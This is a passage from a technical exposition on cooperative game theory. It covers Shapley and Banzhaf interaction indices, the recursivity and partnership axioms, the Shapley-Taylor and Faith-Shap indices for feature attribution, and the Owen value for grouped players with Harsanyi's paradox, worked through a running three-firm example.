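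These axioms determine the form of the index, as they do for single players. Each I(S; v) is a weighted sum of the numbers Δ_S(T), with weights that depend only on the sizes of S, T and N. But the axioms don't relate the weights for pairs to the weights for single players. For example, an index that gives each firm its Shapley value and each pair its dividend satisfies all three axioms.

### Two forms of recursivity

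Recursivity supplies the missing tie, by computing the interaction of a set from attributions in games with fewer players. It comes in two forms, numbered here as in the *Technical Note* (2020) on game-theoretic interactions. They use three ways of making a game smaller:

- In v_[S], the members of S have merged into one player [S], who brings all of them along.
- In v^{−K}, the players in K have left, and the remaining sets keep their worth.
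- In v^{+j}, player j always takes part without claiming a share, so a set T of the other players is worth v(T with j) − v(j).

The first axiom, R1, compares the merged set with its parts:

I(S; v) = I([S]; v_[S]) − Σ I(L; v^{−(S without L)}),

where the sum runs over all nonempty sets L that are smaller than S and lie inside it. From the credit of the merged player, one subtracts what each part of S would receive if the rest of S had left.

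For the pair {1, 2}, the merged player [12] is worth 18 alone, distributor 3 is worth 0 alone, and together they are worth 34. The merged player's Shapley value is (18 + 34)/2 = 26. Without distributor 2, the manufacturer adds 6 or 10, depending on the order in which the players join, and receives the average, 8. Without the manufacturer, distributor 2 receives 0. R1 subtracts these two values from the merged player's, so the interaction of the pair is 26 − 8 − 0 = 18. For the set of all players, R1 becomes the recursive formula that computes dividends from those of smaller coalitions.

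The second axiom, R2, picks any player j in S and compares the others' interaction when j is always present with their interaction when j is always absent:

I(S; v) = I(S without j; v^{+j}) − I(S without j; v^{−j}).

With distributor 2 always present, the manufacturer adds 18 if it comes before distributor 3 and 34 if it comes after, so its value is 26. With distributor 2 absent, the manufacturer's value is 8, and R2 gives 26 − 8 = 18. Exchanging the roles of the two firms gives the same result. Distributor 2 adds 12 or 24 when the manufacturer is always present, which averages to 18, and nothing when the manufacturer is absent, so R2 gives 18 − 0 = 18.

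*An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018), which numbers the axioms the other way round, reports that R1 and R2 are equivalent given linearity, dummy and symmetry. For a pair, we can see why by having the merged player join T in two steps. Player 2 joins first, without player 1, and then player 1 joins with player 2 already there. The merged player's credit is therefore player 2's credit with player 1 absent plus player 1's credit with player 2 present, here 0 + 26. Substituting this sum into R1 cancels player 2's term and leaves R2.

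Both forms assume that players can merge or leave freely. *Interaction indices for games on combinatorial structures with forbidden coalitions* (2011) covers games where this assumption fails because some sets of players cannot form.

Dividends give the same result with less work. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, express the Shapley interaction index as

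I(S) = Σ d(T)/(t − s + 1),

summed over all sets T that contain S. The pair {1, 2} gets its own dividend of 12 in full and half of the dividend of all three firms, which makes 12 + 12/2 = 18.

### What recursivity leaves open

All the calculations with R1 and R2 started from Shapley values for single players, which recursivity did not supply. The theorem of Roubens and Grabisch, as Fujimoto and his co-authors restate it, requires five axioms: linearity, dummy, symmetry, recursivity, and efficiency for single players. Only the Shapley interaction index satisfies all five.

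If 2-efficiency replaces efficiency, the same theorem yields the Banzhaf interaction index. Under 2-efficiency, the values of any two players sum to their value as one merged player. For example, the manufacturer and distributor 2 have Banzhaf values of 17 and 9, and their merged Banzhaf value is 26. Their Shapley values are 18 and 10, which sum to 28, but their merged Shapley value is also 26.

So linearity, dummy, symmetry and recursivity hold for at least two different indices. In fact they hold for one index per semivalue. Take any semivalue, and let p_t(m) be its weight on joining a set of t players in a game of m players. Define

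I(S; v) = Σ p_t(n − s + 1) × Δ_S(T),

summed over all sets T outside S. For one player, s = 1 and this is the semivalue itself. The axioms then follow in turn:

1. Every Δ_S(T) is a fixed combination of worths, so the index is linear.
2. The weights depend only on sizes, so names make no difference.
3. A dummy alone receives its solo worth, as under any semivalue. If S contains a dummy and someone else, the dummy never changes how the others contribute or interact, so every Δ_S(T) is 0.
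4. R2 removes one player from the game and one from the set, and (n − 1) − (s − 1) + 1 = n − s + 1. Both of its terms therefore carry the same weights as I(S; v). Their difference is the sum of p_t(n − s + 1) × [Δ_{S without j}(T with j) − Δ_{S without j}(T)], and the expression in square brackets is Δ_S(T).

R1 follows too, since the first three axioms make it equivalent to R2.

Leave-one-out measures only what a player adds when all the others are already present, so its index for a pair is the interaction in the presence of all other players. In R1, the merged player [12] gets 34 − 0 = 34, the manufacturer without distributor 2 gets 10 − 0 = 10, and distributor 2 without the manufacturer gets 0. The index is therefore 34 − 10 − 0 = 24, which is the interaction in the presence of distributor 3. Even the rule that credits each player with its solo worth passes the test, and its interactions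 are the dividends.

| Rule for single players | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo worth | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Banzhaf value | 17 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 18 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Leave-one-out | 34 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 12 |

The Shapley interactions of the pairs match the Shapley values of the players only by coincidence in this example, but the Banzhaf and Shapley rows for pairs agree in every game with three players. The two indices can differ once there are four players, because each pair gets 1/3 of the four-player dividend under the Shapley index and 1/4 under the Banzhaf index.

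One therefore cannot defend the Shapley value by appealing to the list with recursivity. That list relies on efficiency for single players, both in the game itself and in all the smaller games used in the recursion. Fujimoto and his co-authors add that, once recursivity is on the list, linearity, dummy and symmetry are necessary only for single players, since the recursion determines the values for all larger sets.

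*A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) lists symmetry, linearity, dummy and a recursive relationship as the four classical axioms that the Shapley interaction index satisfies. It does satisfy them, but so does the Banzhaf index, which means the four axioms alone don't single it out. Dhamdhere and his co-authors call the Shapley interaction index the only one that satisfies this list. They can do so because their recursive axiom, which they explain in a footnote, takes the difference between two Shapley values and therefore implicitly includes efficiency. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) state explicitly in *Faith-Shap* that the index is unique if its values for single players are the Shapley values.

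### Partnerships instead of recursion

A second complaint concerns recursivity itself. Fujimoto and his co-authors call it rather technical and "tailor-made", and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) reports the criticism that its only purpose is to make the index unique. People might want a division to satisfy efficiency and symmetry before they know what follows from those axioms, but it is harder to imagine anyone wanting R1 for its own sake.

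The proposed replacement uses partnerships. A set P is a partnership if its members contribute only when all of them are present: adding some but not all of P to a set of outsiders leaves the worth unchanged. A left shoe and a right shoe are a partnership if nobody has a use for one of them. Since a partnership behaves like a single player, Fujimoto and his co-authors require its interaction to equal the value it would have as one merged player:

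I(P; v) = I([P]; v_[P]).

They call this axiom reduced-partnership-consistency. They prove that the Shapley interaction index is the only index that satisfies it together with additivity, symmetry, the dummy axiom, efficiency for single players, and two conditions that keep the weights from being negative. One is Weber's condition for single players, and the other is the corresponding condition for interactions of larger sets.

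This axiom explains the divisor t − s + 1 in the dividend formula. In the unanimity game on T, any set S inside T is a partnership, because no set has any worth unless it contains all of S. Merging S into one player leaves a unanimity game on t − s + 1 players, each with Shapley value 1/(t − s + 1). Linearity extends the result to all games. In the part 12·u_{123} of the example, the merged pair {1, 2} and distributor 3 split the 12 equally, so the pair gets 6.

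In a partnership, R1 subtracts nothing, because once some members have left, the others contribute nothing. The new axiom is thus R1 restricted to its simplest case. Fujimoto and his co-authors prove that the two axioms are equivalent if the index is linear and symmetric and treats a partnership that is a dummy as it would a dummy player. The new axiom is easier to justify, but it admits the same indices, and efficiency is still needed. If 2-efficiency replaces efficiency, their theorem again gives the Banzhaf index.

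It also shows a choice that the recursion hides. In *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Marichal and Roubens define an index that likewise gives single players their Shapley values but allots each set S the fraction s/t of a larger set's dividend. The pair {1, 2} then gets 12 + 2/3 × 12 = 20 instead of 18. The chaining index gives the pair 8 of the last 12 by counting it as two of three claimants, while the Shapley interaction index gives it 6 by counting it as one of two. Fujimoto and his co-authors obtain the chaining index by requiring a partnership's interaction to equal one member's value times a factor that depends only on the partnership's size. This condition and the recursion both sound reasonable, and both indices are efficient for single players, so that property gives no reason to prefer one.

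The complaint leaves out a practical merit of recursivity, which lets anyone with a value for single players in a new kind of game work out how interaction should be defined there. Ridaoui and his co-authors do this for games in which each player chooses a level of participation, and *Bi-capacities* (2007) does it for games in which players can join either of two opposing sides.

### Interactions that sum to the total

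Users of machine-learning models often want instead to split a model's output among single features and pairs of features, with nothing left over or counted twice. The Shapley interaction index cannot do this, because the single players' values already sum to v(N), and the three pairs in the example add another 34. Tsai and his co-authors point out that the interactions would have to sum to 0 for the total to equal v(N).

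Dividends solve the problem if one reports a number for every set, because they sum to v(N) and, as the table of rules showed, satisfy recursivity. But there are 2ⁿ − 1 of them, so a readable explanation includes only sets of up to k players, where k is usually 2. The dividends of larger sets must then be distributed among the included sets. The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices differ in which of these sets receive them.

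The Shapley-Taylor index, due to Dhamdhere and his co-authors, leaves sets of fewer than k players with their own dividends and nothing else. The dividend of each larger set goes in equal parts to the sets of exactly k players inside it. With k = 2, the 12 of the full set adds 4 to each pair:

| Index | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 18 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 68 |
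| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 34 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 34 |

The Shapley-Taylor index equals the Shapley value when k = 1. Its axioms are linearity, dummy, symmetry, efficiency summed over all sets of up to k players, and interaction distribution. In the unanimity game on T, interaction distribution gives 0 to every proper subset of T with fewer than k players. These axioms determine the index uniquely. In the same game, the dummy axiom gives 0 to every set with a member outside T. If T has fewer than k players, only T is left to receive the total of 1 that efficiency requires. Otherwise only the subsets of T with exactly k players are left, and they share the 1 equally by symmetry.

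Recursivity must be dropped. If R1 were applied to the solo worths in the table, it would give the pair {1, 2} an interaction of 18 − 6 − 0 = 12 instead of 16.

Dhamdhere and his co-authors support their choice with a model of three features whose output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. They expect each feature to get 1 and the three pairs to share c, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives these values. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. In a model that is the product of n features, the pairs' total is n/2 times the output, so no single correction works for all models.

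One could make the numbers add up to the total again by subtracting half of each pair's interaction from the Shapley value of both its members. Each feature in the example then keeps 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. The paper prints 1 − c/3, but with that figure the numbers would not add up to the total. Dhamdhere and his co-authors regard such negative main effects as misleading. Their objection is convincing if the numbers are meant to be shares. But the 18 for the pair {1, 2} measures how much more the manufacturer is worth on average when distributor 2 is there, and such differences need not sum to the profit.

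Tsai and his co-authors reject both recursivity and interaction distribution as less natural than the original axioms. They start from a different property of the Shapley value, which is that it gives the best additive approximation to the game. Suppose one predicts the worth of each set by adding up its members' numbers. The prediction must be exact for the empty set and for N, and the squared errors for a set of s players carry a weight proportional to

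(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)].

The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors. Faith-Shap keeps the weights and lets the prediction for a set also include numbers for pairs, or for all sets of up to k players. Many indices satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency over these sets, but Tsai and his co-authors prove that only Faith-Shap also minimises a weighted squared error of this type. The best fit is thus an additional requirement that singles out one index, as recursivity and interaction distribution are for the other indices.

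In the example, Faith-Shap credits each distributor with −2, although adding a distributor never lowers the worth of a set. Subtracting half of each pair's interaction from the Shapley values gives the same figures here, though the two methods generally differ with four or more players. Dhamdhere and his co-authors criticised the negative results of that subtraction. With its negative values, Faith-Shap fits the worths better than the Shapley-Taylor index does. Its predictions miss the worth of every single firm and every pair by 2, which gives a sum of squared errors of 24. The predictions from the Shapley-Taylor index are exact for single firms but miss every pair by 4, which gives a sum of 48.

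The difference can be much larger. In an example from Tsai et al., eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. A group of two or more is worth its number of members minus 0.2 for each pair in it, so all eleven are worth 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. The Shapley-Taylor index gives every person 0, because nobody achieves anything alone, and every pair 0, because the pairs must share the remaining total of 0 equally. It does so even though a group of five is worth 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to define the game. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair −0.1, which is the last arrival's contribution of −1 minus the first arrival's 0, divided by 10. The contributions of people who arrive in between don't affect it.

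Tsai and his co-authors applied Faith-Shap to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In a review with the words "Never forgot", each of the two words counted against a positive classification, but their interaction was strongly positive at 0.818. On excerpts of 15 words, Faith-Shap needed about 890 evaluations of the model to estimate interactions between pairs, while the Shapley-Taylor index needed 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960 to reach the same accuracy. They estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling orders of arrival, so part of the difference may come from the estimation method.

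## Players in groups: the Owen value

Players often belong to groups, such as the subsidiaries of a company or the parties in an alliance. To credit the groups as well as the players, one could add up the Shapley values of each group's members, or treat each group as one player and compute its Shapley value. The two methods generally give different results.

Suppose the manufacturer (player 1) and distributor 2 belong to one company, while distributor 3 is independent. The Shapley values of the manufacturer and distributor 2 sum to 28, but the company's Shapley value is 26 when it is treated as a single player.

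The difference comes from the full set's dividend of 12, which is split equally among the players. The manufacturer and distributor 2 together receive 8 as two of three separate players, but 6 as one company that counts as one of two players.

The Shapley values of a group's members can have a nonzero sum even when the group contributes nothing. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2010), in *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure*, give a game in which players 1 and 2 are worth 0 separately and together, player 3 is worth 3, and the other worths are v(13) = 4, v(23) = 3 and v(123) = 3. The pair {1, 2} adds nothing to the empty set or to player 3, yet its members' Shapley values are 1/6 and −1/3, which sum to −1/6.

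A rule for grouped players therefore needs the group game, or quotient game. Each group counts as one player in this game, and a set of groups has the worth of all their members together. In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a rule under which the payoffs of a group's members sum to the group's Shapley value in the quotient game. An earlier rule by Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze lets each group divide only what it earns by itself. That rule would give the three firms 12, 6 and 0 and leave 16 of the 34 unassigned. Owen's rule suits groups that form to deal with outsiders as a unit, such as trade unions.

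### Orders that keep groups together

Like the Shapley value, the Owen value averages marginal contributions over orders of arrival. It uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. In the example this excludes the two orders in which distributor 3 arrives between the manufacturer and distributor 2. Four orders remain:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
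|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 18 | 0 | 16 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 17 | 9 | 8 |

The Owen values are 17, 9 and 8, and the company's total is 26, as in the group game. Distributor 3 now joins either nobody or the whole company, so the 10 it could earn with the manufacturer alone no longer affects its payoff. That figure still affects how the company's members divide their 26.

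The manufacturer and distributor 2 also received 17 and 9 under the Banzhaf value, because with three players the four remaining orders give equal weight to the four sets that a member of the pair can join. The Owen and Banzhaf values generally differ when there are more players.

For the general formula, let player i belong to a group G with g members, and let there be m groups in all. Suppose i arrives after a collection Q of q other groups and a set S of s members of its own group. Write QS for the set of all these players. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, give the formula

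Owᵢ(v) = Σ Σ [q!(m − q − 1)!/m!] × [s!(g − s − 1)!/g!] × [v(QS with i) − v(QS)],

where the sums run over all such Q and S. The first factor is Shapley's weight for a player among m, applied to the groups. The second is the same weight applied to the members of G. If every player forms a separate group, or if all players form one group, no order is excluded and the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

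The formula involves far fewer sets than Shapley's, because at most one group is partly present in each set. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, use the formula to explain why a bank's forecast of credit losses has changed since the previous run. The players are the inputs that changed, in groups such as loan data, economic scenarios and models. They show that twelve inputs in four groups of three require at most 208 runs of the forecasting system, instead of the 4,096 needed to cover every set. They stress that fewer runs are needed because the Owen value is a different rule, not a quicker way to compute the Shapley value.

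### Two rounds of sharing

Applying the Shapley value twice gives the same payoffs. In the first round, the groups divide v(N) according to their Shapley values in the group game, so the company receives 26 and distributor 3 receives 8. In the second round, the members of each group divide its total according to their Shapley values in an inner game.

*Two-step values for games with two-level communication structure* (Béal, Khmelnitskaya and Solal, 2015) bases the inner game on what part of a group could obtain without the rest. The worth w(S) of a set S of the group's members is the Shapley value that S receives when it takes the group's place in the group game and the other members leave.

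The earlier calculation with R1 gives w(1) = 8 without distributor 2, w(2) = 0 without the manufacturer, and w(12) = 26. The inner game has a surplus of 26 − 8 − 0 = 18, which its Shapley value splits equally. The manufacturer receives 8 + 9 = 17 and distributor 2 receives 0 + 9 = 9.

The two definitions always agree because the average can be taken in two steps. The first step holds fixed the set S of group members who arrive before player i and averages i's contribution over all orders of the groups. Since w(S) is the average of v(QS) − v(Q), and w(S with i) is the same average for S with i, the result is w(S with i) − w(S), which is i's contribution to S in the inner game. The second step averages over the orders of the group's members, which gives the Shapley value of the inner game.

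### The interaction within a pair

The surplus of 18 equals the Shapley interaction of the manufacturer and distributor 2. This follows from recursivity. When all other players are single, the three Shapley values that the axiom R1 combines for a pair {i, j} are w(ij), w(i) and w(j). Hence

w(ij) − w(i) − w(j) = I({i, j}; v).

The second round gives each member its worth in the inner game plus half of the surplus, so

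Owᵢ(v) = φᵢ(v^{−j}) + I({i, j}; v)/2.

Each member of the pair receives its Shapley value in the game without its partner, plus half of their interaction. The other form of recursivity, R2, expresses that interaction as φᵢ(v^{+j}) − φᵢ(v^{−j}), the difference between i's value with j always present and with j always absent. Substituting this gives

Owᵢ(v) = [φᵢ(v^{+j}) + φᵢ(v^{−j})]/2.

The average makes sense because the partner arrives directly before i in half of the orders and directly after i in the other half. It gives (26 + 8)/2 = 17 for the manufacturer and (18 + 0)/2 = 9 for distributor 2.

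If the other players form groups too, the identity holds once each of those groups has merged into one player. The identity also extends to larger groups. R1 has the same form as the recursive definition of dividends, and comparing the two step by step shows that the dividend of S in the inner game is the Shapley interaction of S after the group's other members have left. Each member of the group receives an equal share of this interaction for every set S that contains it.

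Recursivity, which critics find too technical to be attractive as an axiom, can therefore be used to compute what the members of a group gain by staying together. This gain can be negative. In the glove game, each of the two owners of a right-hand glove would receive 1/2 if the other left the game, but as a group they also receive only 1/2. Their interaction is −1/2, and each receives 1/4.

### Owen's five axioms

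Owen lists five axioms. Efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom carry over from the Shapley value, except that additivity now applies only to games with the same groups.

Two conditions replace symmetry. Symmetry within groups requires interchangeable players in the same group to receive the same payoff. This is weaker than Shapley's axiom, which applies to all interchangeable players. Symmetry between groups applies Shapley's axiom to the groups, so two groups that are interchangeable in the group game must receive the same total. The Shapley value violates this condition. In the game 12·u_{123}, for example, the company and distributor 3 are interchangeable as groups, but the Shapley value gives them 8 and 4. The Owen value gives each group 6, so each of the company's two members receives 3.

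The Owen value satisfies all five axioms. The earlier proofs of efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom apply here because they work for an average over any collection of orders. The proof of symmetry still works within groups, because swapping two members of the same group doesn't break up any group. Symmetry between groups holds because each group's total equals its Shapley value in the group game.

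The uniqueness proof again starts from the parts d(T)·u_T of a game. Let m_T be the number of groups with at least one member in T.

1. Players outside T add nothing, so each receives 0. Groups with no member in T therefore receive 0 in total.
2. The other m_T groups are interchangeable in the group game, because the worth is 0 unless all of them are present. By efficiency and symmetry between groups, each receives d(T)/m_T.
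3. Within such a group, the members of T are interchangeable and split the group's amount equally.
4. By additivity, the payoffs in the whole game are the sums of these shares.

In the example, the steps give:

| Set | Dividend | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| {1, 2} | 12 | 6 | 6 | – |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 2 | – | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
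| Total | 34 | 17 | 9 | 8 |

The Owen value differs from the Shapley value only in how it divides the last dividend. That division follows from symmetry between groups in step 2, so anyone who objects to the result has to reject that symmetry.

### When forming a group costs its members

Under the Owen value, players can lose by forming a group, although being able to act together ought to strengthen their position. The manufacturer and distributor 2 receive 28 as separate firms but 26 as one company. John Harsanyi pointed out this paradox in 1977. *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) explains that in unanimity games, players do better by bargaining separately than by joining forces. For example, if ten players are all essential to a result worth 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/10. If nine of them form a group, their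 joint share falls from 9/10 to 1/2, because the group counts as one of two equal claimants.

Merging doesn't always cost the members, however. Take a pair among single players and a set T of t players that contains both. Before the merger, the pair receives the fraction 2/t of T's dividend. Afterwards it receives 1/(t − 1). The pair's total loss is therefore the sum of

d(T) × (t − 2)/[t(t − 1)]

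over all sets T that contain the pair. In the example this is 12 × 1/6 = 2. If the dividends of the larger sets are negative, the pair gains. The two owners of right-hand gloves have Shapley values of 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, and receive 1/2 as a group because they no longer compete to supply the left-hand glove.

*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) presents an economic example from Stefan Krasa, Akram Temimi and Nicholas Yannelis in which a small change turns the gain from merging into a loss. Players 1 and 2 are worth 1 each, and player 3 is worth 43/16. Player 3 and either of the others are together worth 31/8, and all three are worth 83/16. When everyone has the same information, players 1 and 2 are worth 5/2 as a pair, and merging raises each one's payoff from 39/32 to 40/32. If they hold private information, incentive problems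 reduce the pair's worth to 2, and merging lowers each one's payoff from 109/96 to 108/96. The formula accounts for both results, because lowering the pair's worth raises the dividend of the full set from −3/8 to 1/8.

Vidal-Puga reports Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation that players who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for a single one. He tests it with a two-stage bargaining model. Each group first chooses a representative, and then one representative's proposal goes to the other groups for approval. When every group has the same chance of making the proposal, the model leads to the Owen value in many games. Vidal-Puga instead makes a group's chance proportional to its size, so that nobody loses the right to talk by joining a group.

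The groups then divide each dividend of the group game in proportion to their sizes. The company receives its own 18 plus two thirds of the remaining 16, or 28⅔ in total, which is more than the 28 its members would receive separately. Vidal-Puga (2012) reports in the published version of the paper that the paradox disappears for all convex games, in which a player contributes at least as much to a larger set as to any smaller set inside it. The three firms' game is convex because none of its dividends is negative.

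Weighting groups by size creates a new difficulty, because a null player can then change other players' payoffs by joining a group. Suppose players 1 and 2 are worth 1 together and nothing apart, and player 3, who adds nothing to any set, joins player 2's group. The Owen value still gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Under Vidal-Puga's rule, the group {2, 3} has twice the weight of player 1 and receives 2/3, which its members split into 7/12 and 1/12. Player 1 loses 1/6 even though the other group has gained no productive member. Vidal-Puga accepts this because he thinks a game's description does not determine how much bargaining power a null player has.

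An older rule by Anat Levy and Richard McLean also permits weights that reflect size, but in the inner game a part of a group keeps the weight of the whole group. This gives all of the 2/3 to player 2. The null player receives nothing, but player 1 still loses 1/6. The rules divide the 34 of the three firms as follows:

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
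| Shapley value | 18 | 10 | 6 | 28 |
| Owen value | 17 | 9 | 8 | 26 |
| Levy and McLean, weights by size | 18⅔ | 10 | 5⅓ | 28⅔ |
| Vidal-Puga | 18⅓ | 10⅓ | 5⅓ | 28⅔ |

The paradox matters most when the players can choose whether to form a group. Vidal-Puga considers the Owen value a good measure when the groups are given, as in wage bargaining between a firm and a labour union. A bank's loan data does not choose its group either, but the choice of groups still affects the numbers. Distributor 3 is credited with 8 instead of 6 only because the other two firms count as one. Mei and Lin therefore advise analysts to base groups on real operational or economic relationships and to define them before seeing the results.

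### Equal shares of the group's gain

The rules above differ mainly in how much each group receives. One can also accept the company's 26 and divide it differently among its members. Kamijo (2007), in *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*, first gives each member its Shapley value in the game that only its own group plays. The rest of the group's total is what the group has gained by dealing with outsiders, and the members share it equally. For player i in a group G of g members, the payoff is

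φᵢ(game within G) + [φ_G(group game) − v(G)]/g.

Within the company, the manufacturer earns 6 alone and the two firms earn 18 together, so their Shapley values are 12 and 6. The company gains 26 − 18 = 8 by dealing with distributor 3, and each member receives 4 of this gain. The three firms therefore receive 16, 10 and 8.

The Owen value gave 17, 9 and 8. Kamijo's rule gives a different result because of how it divides the dividend of {1, 3}, which is 4. Both rules give 2 of it to the company. The Owen value passes this 2 on to the manufacturer, who made the deal with distributor 3 possible, while Kamijo's rule gives 1 to each member of the company.

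Kamijo keeps efficiency, additivity and symmetry between groups, but weakens the null-player axiom and strengthens symmetry within groups. A null player must receive 0 only if its group is a dummy in the group game and so gains nothing from outsiders. Members who are interchangeable in their own group's game must receive the same payoff, even if one of them is more useful to outsiders. These five axioms determine the rule uniquely. When player 3 joins player 2's group in the game u_{12}, both members are worth nothing within their group, so Kamijo's rule gives them 1/4 each.

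This kind of sharing is common in families and mutual aid societies, which support members whether or not they contribute. Calvo and Gutiérrez make the idea precise with a condition they call population solidarity, which requires all members of a group to gain or lose the same amount when an outsider enters or leaves the game. If distributor 3 leaves, the manufacturer and distributor 2 receive only 12 and 6. Under Kamijo's rule each loses 4, whereas under the Owen value they lose 5 and 3.

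Calvo and Gutiérrez also show that under the Owen value, a newcomer can change the division within a group without affecting the group's total. Suppose player 1 owns 0.9 units of left-hand gloves, player 2 owns 0.9 units of right-hand gloves, and player 3 owns 0.1 units of each. A matching pair is worth 1, and a fraction of a pair is worth that fraction of 1. If players 1 and 2 form a group, each receives 0.45. If player 4 then arrives with 0.1 units of left-hand gloves, the group still receives 0.9, but player 1's payoff falls to 0.425 and player 2's rises to 0.475.

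Player 2 has become more valuable because it could now also trade with player 4, while player 1 has gained a competitor. A rule meant to measure contributions should reflect that change, even if the result seems odd to someone who expects partners to gain or lose together.

Solidarity also makes groups unstable if members can be expelled. As Calvo and Gutiérrez point out, whenever a group gains from outsiders, each of its other members would receive more if the group expelled a null player. In the game u_{12}, player 2 receives 1/4 in a group with the null player 3 and 1/2 without player 3. Kamijo's rule does not resolve Harsanyi's paradox either, since the company still receives 26. It has an advantage over the Owen value when the group is fixed and its members want to share equally. *An axiomatic and non-cooperative approach to the multi-step Shapley value* (Li, Zheng and Li, 2021) extends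 the rule to groups within groups.

### Characterisations without additivity

Both rules can be justified without additivity. Calvo and Gutiérrez recount a 1996 theorem by Calvo, Javier Lasaga and Eyal Winter that derives the Owen value from efficiency and two conditions on departures. For any two members of the same group, the first must lose as much when the second leaves the game as the second would lose if the first left. The same must hold for the totals of any two groups when one of the groups leaves.

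In the example, the manufacturer would receive 8 without distributor 2, and distributor 2 would receive 0 without the manufacturer. Their payoffs must therefore exceed 8 and 0 by the same amount and sum to 26, which gives 17 and 9. Each would lose 9 if the other left, which is half of their interaction.

Under Kamijo's rule they would lose 8 and 10, so the condition fails within the group. Calvo and Gutiérrez prove that replacing this condition with population solidarity gives Kamijo's rule, provided that putting all players into one group has the same effect as having no groups. The choice between the two rules is therefore a choice between having the members of a group depend on each other equally and having them share equally in what outsiders bring. Both theorems also apply to voting games, where a set is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The sum of two voting games is generally not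 a voting game, but neither theorem uses additivity.

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya instead adapt Young's argument for the Shapley value. They replace additivity and the null-player axiom with marginality, under which a player's payoff depends only on its own marginal contributions. Marginality, efficiency and the two symmetry conditions together determine the Owen value.

In the example's game 12·u_{123}, the two groups receive 6 each, so the firms receive 3, 3 and 6. Adding 12·u_{12} leaves distributor 3's contributions unchanged, so by marginality it still receives 6. The company then gets the other 18 of the total of 24, and its two members, which are interchangeable, get 9 each. Distributor 2 makes the same contributions in the full game, so it receives 9 there too. In 4·u_{13} + 12·u_{123}, the two groups are interchangeable and get 8 each. Distributor 3 makes the same contributions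 in the full game, so it also gets 8 there. The manufacturer gets the remaining 34 − 9 − 8 = 17.

Three further characterisations, by He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, weaken symmetry between groups. In the weak form, two groups must receive equal totals only if every member of one and every member of the other are useless without each other. This covers 12·u_{123} but not 4·u_{13}, where distributor 3 can cooperate with the manufacturer in distributor 2's absence. Another axiom therefore has to determine how the company and distributor 3 divide the 4. The three theorems do this in different ways:

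- *Invariance across games.* This axiom compares 4·u_{13} with 4·u_{123}. Both games have the same total, and in both the company and distributor 3 can achieve nothing without each other. Distributor 3 must therefore receive the same amount in both, which is 2. The theorem also uses efficiency, additivity, symmetry within groups and the null-player axiom.
- *A stronger form of marginality.* A player's payoff may depend only on its contributions to sets made up of whole other groups and members of its own group. Distributor 3 adds 0 to the empty set and 4 to the company in both games, so it again receives 2. Efficiency and symmetry within groups complete the list, and additivity is unnecessary.
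- *Removal of null players.* Here nobody's payoff may change when a null player leaves. Without distributor 2, the manufacturer and distributor 3 are useless without each other and divide the 4 equally. This theorem uses efficiency and two conditions on payoff differences between games, one for members of the same group and one for groups, and likewise does without additivity.

These theorems help someone who accepts equal totals only for groups that depend on each other completely, but not someone troubled by Harsanyi's paradox. Even the weak condition splits the 12 in 12·u_{123} equally between the company and distributor 3, which causes the company's loss of 2.

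## Trees with several levels: the levels value

Groups often contain smaller groups. In the European Parliament, members belong to national parties, the parties belong to parliamentary groups, and some of those groups have subgroups (Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and colleagues, 2013, *Share functions for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*). Owen suggested in 1977 that his value could be extended to such hierarchies (Besner, 2018, *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values*). Winter worked out the extension, now called the levels value, in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989).

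Winter's levels structure is a sequence of partitions, each of which divides all the players into separate groups. In the first partition every player is alone, each later partition merges groups from the previous one, and the last has all players in a single group. The sequence forms a tree with the full set of players at its root and single players at its leaves. At each branching, a set of players splits into smaller sets, which are called branches here even if they contain only one player. Branches that split from the same set are siblings.

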